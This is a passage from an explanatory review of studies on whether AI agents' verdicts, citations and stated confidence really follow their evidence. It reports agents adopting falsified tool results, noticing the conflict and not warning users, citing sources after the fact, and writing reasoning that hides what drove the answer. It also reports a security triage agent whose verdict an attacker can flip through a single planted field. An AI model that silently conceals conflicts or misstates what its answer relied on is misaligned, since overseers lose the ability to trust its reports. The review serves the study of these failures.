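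Asking the model to quote the code before relying on a note gave a smaller gain, which could also be due to chance. Printing the cited line beside each note had no effect, even when the line contradicted the note.

Instructions also had limited effects on agents with other tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models altered results from web searches, document summaries and calculations. Telling six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the share of altered calculations they adopted from 40% to 30%, and the share of altered search results from 75% to 70%. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) also found that sceptical prompts helped only modestly, and that persistently misleading tool results could leave agents worse off than having no results.

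Liu and Gao had more success when they moved the checking out of the audit:

1. A separate call receives the function and the analyser's claims. It marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line that decides it.
2. The audit call receives the confirmed notes, the unclear ones labelled as such, and a list of the claims that the code contradicts.

They fixed this method in advance and ran it once on 300 new pairs. For deepseek-chat, detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with 23 flaws gained and 6 lost. Its accuracy with true notes did not change. For qwen-plus, detection under false assurances rose from 78% to 84% and detection with true notes fell by 5 points, but both changes could be due to chance.

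In earlier trials, listing the refuted claims raised detection by 13 points, and silently removing them raised it by 6. The missing-alarm problem may explain the difference. Telling the auditor that the code contradicts "pps_id >= 0 is checked" also tells it that the check is missing, so the list restores the warning that the false note had replaced.

The method doubles the number of model calls. It works because the code shows whether most of the claims are true. A security agent that receives a false travel record has no equivalent source, so the separate check would have to use another system, such as the employee's calendar.

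### False evidence can cause a verdict

For ten of the 83 vulnerable functions, deepseek-chat found the flaw with true notes and missed it with false ones. Only one function changed in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the ten. Those verdicts depended causally on the notes. The notes also supported them, in the sense that a real check for negative values would have been a good reason to call that operation safe, but the verdicts were wrong because the check did not exist.

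An auditor that believes whatever its tools return can therefore do well in an ablation, so someone still has to establish that what the tools returned was true.

A correct verdict doesn't show that its evidence was true either. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that releases a block of memory and then reads from it, which is a serious flaw. An outdated comment wrongly indicated that an earlier step had released the memory. The model correctly answered "vulnerable", but it relied on the comment and put the flaw in the wrong place, so a programmer who trusted its explanation might have repaired the wrong line.

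Hu and colleagues report that about 60% of correct verdicts came with invented or uncheckable claims, but in their detailed results, only Claude Sonnet 5 comes close to that figure. The other three models made uncheckable claims in 19–28% of answers and rarely cited outside knowledge.

Similar failures can occur when an agent sorts security alerts, where an intruder may have written some of the text it reads. Sophena Wilson of Microsoft tested such an agent in *The Weight of Evidence*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026, altering exactly one piece of evidence in each trial. A single field under an attacker's control could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning stayed coherent, so the work would still look good to a reader. Wilson recommends monitoring for alerts that the agent silently closes before monitoring for those it noisily escalates.

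The AI Village, which hosted the poster, has published an abstract but not the underlying data. The abstract omits the number of trials, how often the verdict changed, and whether Wilson repeated the unaltered cases. It shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

### Whether deferring to a reliable tool is reasonable

Liu and Gao told the models in the prompt that the analysis was "exact for this function's code". Someone who believed that would have little reason to repeat the analyser's work, so the models arguably behaved sensibly.

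Copying a tool can be the better choice for a model that is less accurate than the tool. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small language models a trained classifier for sorting research papers by subject. The answers of the largest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, matched the classifier's 97.6–99.2% of the time. Copying was better than answering without tools in all three groups of papers. The classifier was right about 30%, 44% and 71% of the time, and the model alone about 16%, 20% and 42%. But the model could also have obtained a score meant to show when the classifier was likely to be wrong, and in 83% of cases it answered after only one tool call.

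*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) defines appropriate reliance as the choice with the lowest expected total cost, including the cost of checks. In one of its 324 scenarios, a test cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, so the best choice was to skip it. Six of seven models chose the test anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol skipped it, and chose optimally at all three stages in 314 of the scenarios.

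The same reasoning gives a rough threshold for code audits. Let *q* be the share of audited functions that contain a flaw concealed by a false assurance. The separate check raised deepseek-chat's detection of such flaws by 12 points, so, leaving aside any change in false positives, it pays when

*q* × 0.12 × cost of a missed flaw > cost of a check

If missing a flaw is 10,000 times as bad as having to run a check, the check is worth doing once *q* exceeds about 1 in 1,200. So whether it is reasonable to defer to the tool depends on how often it gives false assurances, which an overseer cannot learn from one report.

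The asymmetry is harder to defend than deference in general. The prompt described the alarms and the assurances as equally exact, yet most of the models doubted the alarms more. The many false alarms that real analysers produce could justify some of that doubt. But a missed flaw usually does more harm than a false alarm, so there is reason to check assurances at least as carefully.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether tools override answers that models can reach alone. Across 14 models, the agents adopted 35.5% of the moderately altered calculations overall, and 33.5% of those on problems they had already solved without the tool. Adopting the tool's answer may be reasonable even on those problems, because a model that is right 90% of the time should usually defer to a calculator that is right 99.9% of the time.

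In a comparison on six models, the agents adopted 40.2% of the wrong calculations when a tool returned them and 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. The two conditions also differed in whether the agent could use the tool, so the labeled source alone may not explain the gap.

Agents that noticed a conflict and did not report it are harder to excuse. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of runs and the correct value in 64–73%. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted an altered search result or calculation warned the user. A reader of one of the other answers would see a tool result and a conclusion that followed from it, with no indication that the model might have reached a different conclusion.

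## Sources cited after the answer was already settled

In Yang and colleagues' study, models often adopted a tool's wrong answer to a problem they had already solved without the tool. But a model can also settle on an answer from what it learned in training, run a search anyway, and cite a document that happens to agree.

Suppose someone asks a search agent for the capital of Germany. The agent retrieves a page containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", answers "Berlin" and cites the page. The citation is correct, because the page supports the answer. But the agent would have answered "Berlin" whatever it retrieved, so the page had no effect on the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues use this example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) and call the behaviour *post-rationalization*. They call a citation *faithful* only if the model retrieved the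 document, the document supports the statement (support), and the document causally affected the statement (causal reliance).

Post-rationalization does little harm when the model already knows the answer from training, as with a question about Berlin. But an investigating agent can't have learned in training whether an intruder used d.hale's password last night. If it settles on "benign" before searching, it is guessing from the alert, and citing a travel record makes the guess look as if it were based on evidence.

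### Planting an answer's words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The added phrase was not evidence, so a model that read for meaning should have ignored it. When the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered document 57% of the time if that document was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% if it was a random document.

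These rates don't show how often the model would have cited the same documents with nothing added. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 with that control:

1. A model receives a question and five retrieved passages. It must end every sentence of its answer with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers copy four words from one sentence to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence, and ask again.
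3. They find the matching sentence in the new answer and check whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, researchers asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

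The effect of planting the words is

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

The control matters because the second term varies so much with the choice of passage. These are the results for the untrained base model across four sets of questions:

| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them |
|---|---|---|
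| Retrieved, but not cited in the first answer for that sentence | 3–15% | 0% |
| Swapped in from an unrelated question | 2–11% | under 1% |
| Already cited for another sentence, counting a citation anywhere in the answer | 79–90% | 100% |

The top row has a zero because removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the researchers had set the model always to choose its most likely next word, so it repeats its original answer. For the bottom row, they had selected passages that the model already cited, so every control run cited them too. Planting the words therefore lowered the citation rate to 79–90%, though someone who saw only that figure could mistake it for evidence of rampant post-rationalization. Counting only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the words gives an attributable rate of 11 to 20 percentage points for those passages.

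### Rewarding correct answers did not improve the citations

Khan and Bhuyan used the top row's method as their main measure. They compared the base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three search agents that other groups had trained from it by reinforcement learning. In that training, a model attempts many questions and receives a reward when its final answer matches a reference answer. The table shows how often each model's citation followed the planted words:

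| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That figure fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI was one in eleven. Across all three sets, 145 of 1,123 citations were unfaithful, or about one in eight.

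The training produced no detectable improvement. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any set, and the experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. R-Search was worse on all four sets, but only the difference on RAGTruth was significant (3.0 points, 95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). The rewards did not depend on the citations, so an agent that found the right answer but cited the wrong passage lost no reward. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to the training and penalising a model whose citation follows the planted words.

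The comparison did not test these agents as they normally work, because they learned to search over several rounds but here received five fixed passages and could not search. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, against 37% for the base model, so the remaining answers may not be comparable. The agents also had further training that the base model did not, so the results can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of further training in general.

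Also, a citation that moves may not be unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage contains the claim's words, so a model that cites it might be following its instructions. They did not check the flagged cases by hand.

The test changes the citation but not the answer. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article about him and then attached the wrong source. Someone would have to remove the article to find out whether the answer depended on it. The citations that stayed in place may also be unfaithful, because a model that remembers an answer and then carefully picks a passage that supports it passes the planting test every time.

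### Activation patching and the decision to cite

Researchers can also look for the cause of a citation inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each word separately. In *activation patching*, a form of internal ablation or substitution, researchers run the model on two slightly different texts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

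van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, applied the technique to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in June 2026. The tasks were simple factual questions such as the capital of Uganda. In one run, the model received a document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. In the other, it received an irrelevant sentence of the same structure. After giving the answer, the model could either open a square bracket to begin a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured how strongly it preferred the bracket and calculated

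score = (patched run − irrelevant run) ÷ (relevant run − irrelevant run)

In an invented example, the preference is +4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. Copying one activation into the irrelevant run raises the preference to −2. That activation restores 2 of the 8 points of difference, so its score is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.

No single component controlled citing. Restoring one component typically recovered 10–30% of the preference, but corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of it. Replacing the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. That activation apparently carries the information that the document has already mentioned Uganda. The activation at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

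The researchers then strengthened the components that promoted citing, multiplying their outputs by 1.2. This restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out. Multiplying the outputs of another set of components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On 6,808 harder questions with several documents, strengthening the components that promoted citing raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

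van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names, and that citing may run in parallel to answering. The first conclusion would be stronger if some of the irrelevant documents had mentioned Uganda without naming its capital. With documents about other subjects, a match of names and genuine support always go together. The second remains a hypothesis, because they did not trace how the model produced its answers. They also studied only one fairly small model.

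### Decoding and steering an answer before the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigating agent's reasoning often becomes part of its report. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a hint in the prompt could determine a model's answer while the written reasoning gave other reasons and didn't mention the hint. Anthropic researchers ran the same kind of test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length, and found that the rate at which models acknowledged the hints they had used was often below 20%.

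Those experiments compared inputs and outputs. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, instead looked for the answer inside the model before it had written any reasoning. They tested five small models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question. One question asked whether a sentence about a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone contained an anachronism.

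For each question, they recorded the activations at the last point in the prompt, just after "Let's think step by step:". They averaged these over the practice questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

*w* = average for "yes" − average for "no"

The result is a direction, *w*, in the space of activations. For each new question, the researchers measured how closely the model's activations pointed along *w*. If questions the model goes on to answer "yes" score higher than those it answers "no", its eventual answer was already readable from the activations. The table gives how well the scores separate the two groups as AUROC, the measure used earlier for ranking alerts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other columns show how often a model changed a correct answer when the researchers deleted its reasoning or replaced it with reasoning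 that implied the opposite answer.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Changed when reasoning was deleted | Changed after contrary reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports claims | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The answers were hardest to read in advance on the logic puzzles, where reasoning also improved accuracy the most on average. The models probably worked out more of the answer to these puzzles as they wrote.

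An answer can be readable in the activations without having any influence. To test its influence, Cox and colleagues used *steering*. While the model wrote, they added a multiple of *w* to its activations:

new activations = old activations + α × *w*

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to *w*. Pushing along *w* changed more answers than the control did for every model and task. At high strengths, though, the control also changed about half the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing.

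Some of the steered reasoning was coherent but false. One model normally answered no when asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated correct facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. But when a language model classified 200 of the changed answers, it found both false facts and a conclusion that did not follow in 108 of them, so steering often just damaged the reasoning. Steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, and may have partly changed that answer directly.

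### Whether newer models differ

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering may depend more on what they write. When Cox and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, early answers were harder to decode on three of the four tasks, and steering changed barely more answers than the control did.

The difficulty of the question also matters. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, the researchers could decode the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On hard graduate-level science questions, they found signs of genuine reasoning, and when a model wrote that it was reconsidering, there was usually a large internal change at the same point.

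Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off models' reasoning after each sentence and forced them to answer. They kept only problems on which reasoning had made a clear difference. The answer typically settled in a single step, after 13–23% of the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model and 43–68% for GPT-OSS 20B. Much of what followed looked like checking but had almost no effect on the answer. Unlike an investigating agent, which receives a new result after each query, these models received no new information while they reasoned.

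The most recent test of whether models can report what they relied on is *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers gave eleven leading models factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and required each model to end with a line naming any information its answer depended on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer originally but gave it at most once in the four reruns. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer in at least three reruns or had not given it originally.

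Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. The other two credited suggestions more often, but also when they had made no difference:

| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited suggestions that had no influence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the suggestions that influenced its answer and correctly left out 77% of those that didn't. The average of the two, 0.66, was the highest score of the eleven models, and guessing would score 0.50. So the newer reasoning models may settle later on hard problems, but their reports still don't reliably show which information changed their answers.

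Training helped when it used the results of such removal tests. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to name the information in its final line if removing it would have changed the answer, and otherwise to write "none". Its score rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for user suggestions and from 0.72 to 0.84 for tool outputs. When they instead trained it to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74 but the final line still scored only 0.50. In high-stakes settings, they recommend using such statements in addition to re-runs with the information removed, not as a replacement for them.

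### When an early leaning does harm

Most alerts are false alarms, so an agent can sensibly start out leaning towards "benign". This leaning is harmless if contrary evidence would still overturn it.

The table from Cox and colleagues shows that an early answer can still be changed. On the anachronism questions, the answer could be read almost perfectly in advance and the models hardly needed their reasoning, but contrary reasoning still changed most of their answers.

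Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, come closer to an investigation. In November 2026 they gave ten search agents questions about invented people and events, so that no model could know the answers. In some runs, the user added a wrong guess: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure". Because the researchers had written every document, they could record whether the agent retrieved a document that contradicted the guess, whether it opened it, and what it answered. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell when the user supplied the wrong guess:

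| Model | Correct answers | Retrieved contrary evidence | Opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 (a slight rise) | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |

The wrong guess did not measurably affect Claude Opus 5 or two Claude Sonnet models. GPT-5.6 Luna often failed to retrieve the contrary evidence, perhaps because it put the guessed name into its searches and the keyword search returned documents about that person. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the evidence but opened it less often. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it and still followed the wrong guess in about 45% of those runs.

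A remedy for one of these failures may not work for another. Telling Qwen3-Next to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised its accuracy by 23.0 points. The same instruction also made MiniMax M2.5 open contrary evidence more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

A user's guess differs from an agent's own leaning because a model may defer to the user. When Xiao and Yu asked the agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Deference to a supplied opinion can be strong. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models that evaluate other agents' work a false note from an earlier screening, attributed to an authority. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it, even though the models gathered decisive evidence with their tools. In some runs a model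 checked the evidence, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. A security agent that receives an alert already marked "probably benign" is in a similar position.

### A verdict before each query

Ablation alone can't establish whether a leaning would yield to contrary evidence. In the Lisbon table, agent B returned "malicious" in 5 of 100 runs with no search results and in 4 with all three. Two very different agents would produce those figures:

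| Results shown with the alert | Agent that responds to evidence | Agent that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| The original three | 4 | 4 |
| No approved trip, and a rule forwarding mail outside | 94 | 9 |

The bottom row is also invented. Removing the original results has almost no effect on either agent, because they only confirmed the answer each agent would have given anyway. But the agent in the middle column would have detected an intruder if there had been one.

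To tell them apart, an experimenter can take a verdict before each query and then supply contrary results:

1. Save the agent's state before its first query and again after each result.
2. At every saved point, make copies, ask them for an immediate verdict and discard them. The share that answer "malicious" shows how the leaning develops.
3. Return to a saved point and let the agent make its next query, but supply a contrary result. The travel system might show that d.hale has no trip, or the mailbox search might find a forwarding rule.
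4. Ask for a verdict, and repeat from the same point with the original result. The difference is the effect of the contrary evidence at that stage.
5. Supply the same full set of results in a different order. If the forwarding rule leads to "malicious" when it comes first but not when it comes third, the agent has become harder to move.

Discarding the copies in step 2 keeps the early verdict from influencing the rest of the run. A separate group of runs could leave the verdict in the record to test whether writing it down makes the agent stick to it. The result would matter for designs like AIDA, in which the Strategist must commit to a thesis.

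The contrary result also has to be strong enough to justify changing the verdict. Suppose one alert in a hundred is an attack. A finding ten times as likely in an attack as in a harmless case raises the chance of an attack only to about 9%. An agent that still answers "benign" would usually be right, although an overseer might want the case escalated. A finding 200 times as likely in an attack raises the chance to about 67%, and an agent that still answers "benign" then has a fixed verdict.

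Supplying the evidence bypasses the search, so an agent with GPT-5.6 Luna's pattern could pass this test and still miss attacks. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) likewise distinguishes bias in how a model interprets evidence from bias in which evidence it selects. The experimenter therefore also needs runs in which the agent has to find the contrary record in the mailbox log or the travel system. If the agent escalates when given the forwarding rule but closes the alert when it has to search, the problem is in its queries, and telling it to weigh evidence more carefully would not help.

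## Whether stated confidence follows the evidence

The tests so far have looked at an agent's verdict. Most agents also state how confident they are, and this number can change even when the verdict doesn't. If agent A still answers "benign" without the travel record but its confidence falls from 97% to 60%, the record affected its assessment. Some companies also act on this number by letting their software close any alert that an agent calls benign with high confidence.

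### Calibration, the Brier score and expected calibration error

Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the agent is right. Of all the verdicts that an agent gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. For alerts, it is convenient to turn confidence into *p*, the stated probability of an attack. "Malicious, 80% confident" becomes *p* = 0.80, and "benign, 80% confident" becomes *p* = 0.20. Let *y* be 1 if the alert really was an attack and 0 if it was not. Then

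Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bins, usually ten of equal width, and compares what the agent stated with what happened in each:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |share of attacks − average *p*|

Suppose an agent assigns a 30% probability of attack to 100 alerts, and 20 of them are attacks. It assigns 90% to another 100 alerts, and 80 of them are attacks. It is off by 10 points in both bins, so its ECE is 0.10, and its Brier score is 0.17.

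Brier score and ECE can rank systems differently. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026) had three language models classify 1,500 emails, 49% of which were phishing. The models had Brier scores of 0.18 to 0.23 and an ECE of 0.16 to 0.22. A program that gave every email a 49% chance of being phishing would have a better ECE than all three, at almost zero, but a worse Brier score, at 0.25.

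### A calibrated agent that has examined nothing

In ALERT-BENCH, 225 of the 1,247 alerts were attacks, or 18%. Consider an agent that runs no searches and says "18%" every time. Its ECE is |0.1804 − 0.18| = 0.0004, so it is almost perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is

0.1804 × (1 − 0.1804) ≈ 0.148

That is better than any of the language models did on the emails, but only because attacks are rarer here, which makes it easier for a constant forecast to be nearly right.

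The agent would be useless in practice. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule that says to escalate an alert when

*p* ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The constant agent would then escalate all 1,247 alerts.

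For this reason, researchers also measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends. The constant agent has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. But a good AUROC does not prove that an agent used its search results either. An agent could run no searches and report 100% when the alert carries one of the two telltale rule numbers and 0.5% otherwise. On ALERT-BENCH, it would have an ECE of almost zero, a Brier score of 0.004 and an AUROC of 0.989.

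Forecasts can even be calibrated after they are made. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to judge whether proposed software fixes would work. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average probability of 73%, but only 35% of the fixes worked, and the ECE was 0.42. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success, reduced the ECE to 0.01. The correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. The agents were no better at telling good fixes from bad ones, but a reader who saw only the corrected ECE would think they were very good at it.

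### Confidence in security agents and other tool users

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the network of a large technology company and had language models sort its alerts. Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite wrongly closed 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. Canale then added a safeguard that let the model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and a separate risk score was below 0.9. The model still closed 17 of the 31, so its confidence was at least 0.9 in each of those 17 mistakes.

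The safeguard was even less effective for a small model that Canale trained on labelled alerts. It stated a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because every training example used 0.9. In one version of the complete system, 25 attacks depended on the model's verdicts, and those verdicts hid 15 of them. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the model's internal probability for its verdict instead of asking the model for a number, but did not test this.

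Searching can itself raise an agent's confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools. On one set of general-knowledge questions, that confidence averaged 0.88 without a search tool, 0.90 with one, and 0.95 after training to use it. Some increase in confidence is reasonable, since the trained version answered 43% of all the questions correctly, up from 16%, but the increase extended to answers that were still wrong. A tool for running code had the opposite effect on a set of competition mathematics problems, where confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.97 to 0.87 after training with the tool.

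Developers can instruct a model to base its confidence on how well the evidence supports the verdict, as Tsegai and colleagues report for AIDA's Judge. Testing whether a model follows such an instruction requires changing the evidence and checking whether the stated confidence changes.

### The same question with different evidence

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, did this with medical cases and with questions that take several steps to answer. One question is who the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion appointed as arbitrator. One paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, another the convert as Ali, and a third the arbitrator as Abu Musa Ashaari.

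The researchers showed a model different combinations of paragraphs and had it answer ten times from each to measure its real chance of success. They measured its confidence before it answered as the probability it assigned to answering now instead of seeking more information. On questions like this one, the model's confidence averaged 0.71 once it had the first two paragraphs, but it succeeded only 6% of the time. Every relevant paragraph raised its confidence, although only the last made the question answerable.

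A case of Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder in newborns, shows the same problem:

| Evidence shown | Correct answers | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The X-ray only suggests a blockage, while the biopsy settles the diagnosis. Before training, the model was nearly certain at every stage. After Li and colleagues trained it to predict its success rate from each combination of evidence, its confidence rose mainly when the biopsy result arrived. It was still too confident when it had only the patient's history.

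They also prove why ordinary calibration misses this. A forecast's squared error splits into two parts:

total error = error in each case's average + error in how confidence changes within a case

An agent that always states a case's average success rate, whatever evidence it has, is calibrated and has no error of the first kind. All its error comes from not adjusting its confidence to the evidence.

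Other studies disagree about how well models do this without being trained to. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model's confidence fell when the evidence was weaker or incomplete. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), removing two thirds of a video's frames changed confidence by less than 6%. The paper treats this as a failure, but confidence should fall only when the model is less likely to be right. The error rate at a given level of confidence stayed about the same, so the remaining frames may have been enough to answer the questions.

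### A chest X-ray agent with a written-down belief

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, combined calibration with ablation. Their agent, from November 2025, estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows a particular finding, such as a collapsed lung. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts from a prior probability, based on the data set's statistics or on its first impression of the image.
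2. A small vision-language model chooses to probe, claim, abstain or stop.
3. If it probes, a separate tool returns a score and sometimes a region of the image. The software then updates the belief by a weighted average: new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × score. The agent can then choose again, usually up to a limit of three steps.
4. A claim pushes the belief closer to 0 or 1, abstaining sets it to 0.5, and stopping leaves it alone. Each of these ends the run.
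5. If the agent never probed, the software discards its belief and returns the prior.

With a belief of 0.30, a score of 0.80 and α = 0.5, the new belief is 0.55. The belief depends on the score by arithmetic, so no experiment is needed to show it. The rule about probing also stops the agent from becoming confident without consulting the tool. After one probe, however, the agent can raise its confidence by making a claim, with no further evidence. If claiming squares the odds, a belief of 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 0.94 (16 to 1).

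The arithmetic does not show whether the score depended on the part of the image that the agent cited. To test this, Huang and colleagues took 77 cases in which the trained agent had used evidence, masked the region it had adopted, and reran the agent. Its Brier score rose from 0.441 to 0.470. They conclude that the region was causally integral to the decision.

The experiment does not establish this, because it had no control that masked an equal-sized region elsewhere, and a blank patch might disturb the model wherever it appears. The paper's separate test of the tool suggests that this matters. Masking the area that human annotators had marked lowered the tool's score by 0.133, and masking a random area lowered it by 0.084, nearly two thirds as much. The paper also reports no confidence interval for the increase of 0.029 and no repeat runs on the unmasked images.

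A drop in accuracy is also a poor measure of dependence. Suppose masking lowers the belief from 0.6 to 0.4 in two cases, one with the finding and one without. The squared error rises by 0.20 in the first and falls by 0.20 in the second, so the Brier score stays the same even though both verdicts have flipped. But when the finding is present, a drop in belief from 0.40 to 0.376 raises the squared error by 0.029 without changing the verdict. A better measure is how far the belief moves, minus how far it moves when an equal area elsewhere is masked.

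It is unclear what the researchers masked. The 77 cases came from their best configuration, in which the evidence was a score from an external model that they describe as non-visual, and such a score has no region to mask. When the trained agent used the visual tool instead, its Brier score was 0.499, slightly worse than the 0.491 it got with probing disabled.

Their main results table also uses the non-visual source. The 18% improvement they report compares the trained agent's 0.403 with that 0.491. The same table has a "Baseline" row with a score of 0.401, which the trained agent did not beat. They never discuss this row, so it may be a misprint. Either way, always answering "50%" would have scored 0.25, far better than any of these scores.

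### Agents that call a result useless and search again

An agent may also assess its evidence correctly but not act on that assessment. In October 2026, Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. Seven agents answered questions by searching a small set of Wikipedia paragraphs, with a limit of eight actions. In some runs, the researchers replaced every search result with a paragraph about something else.

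After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless, and then discarded the copy. For most models, they did this later, using saved conversations. The agents whose judgments they recorded called the irrelevant results useless 97–100% of the time.

Most agents kept searching after five useless results in a row. Five of the seven answered at that point on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284, but when the researchers made it answer then, it got 114 right. It had already learned many of the answers in training.

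To check whether useless results had any influence on stopping, Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same step:

contrast = P(answers now | every result so far judged useless) − P(answers now | latest judged useless, an earlier one judged useful)

The contrast is positive if an agent stops because useless results accumulate, and zero if it stops based only on how long it has run. All four open models tested had a negative contrast, between −0.11 and −0.02. This could mean that agents sensibly answer once they have found something useful, but in a further analysis of the three smaller models, each additional useless result changed the chance of answering by only −0.02 to −0.01. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to.

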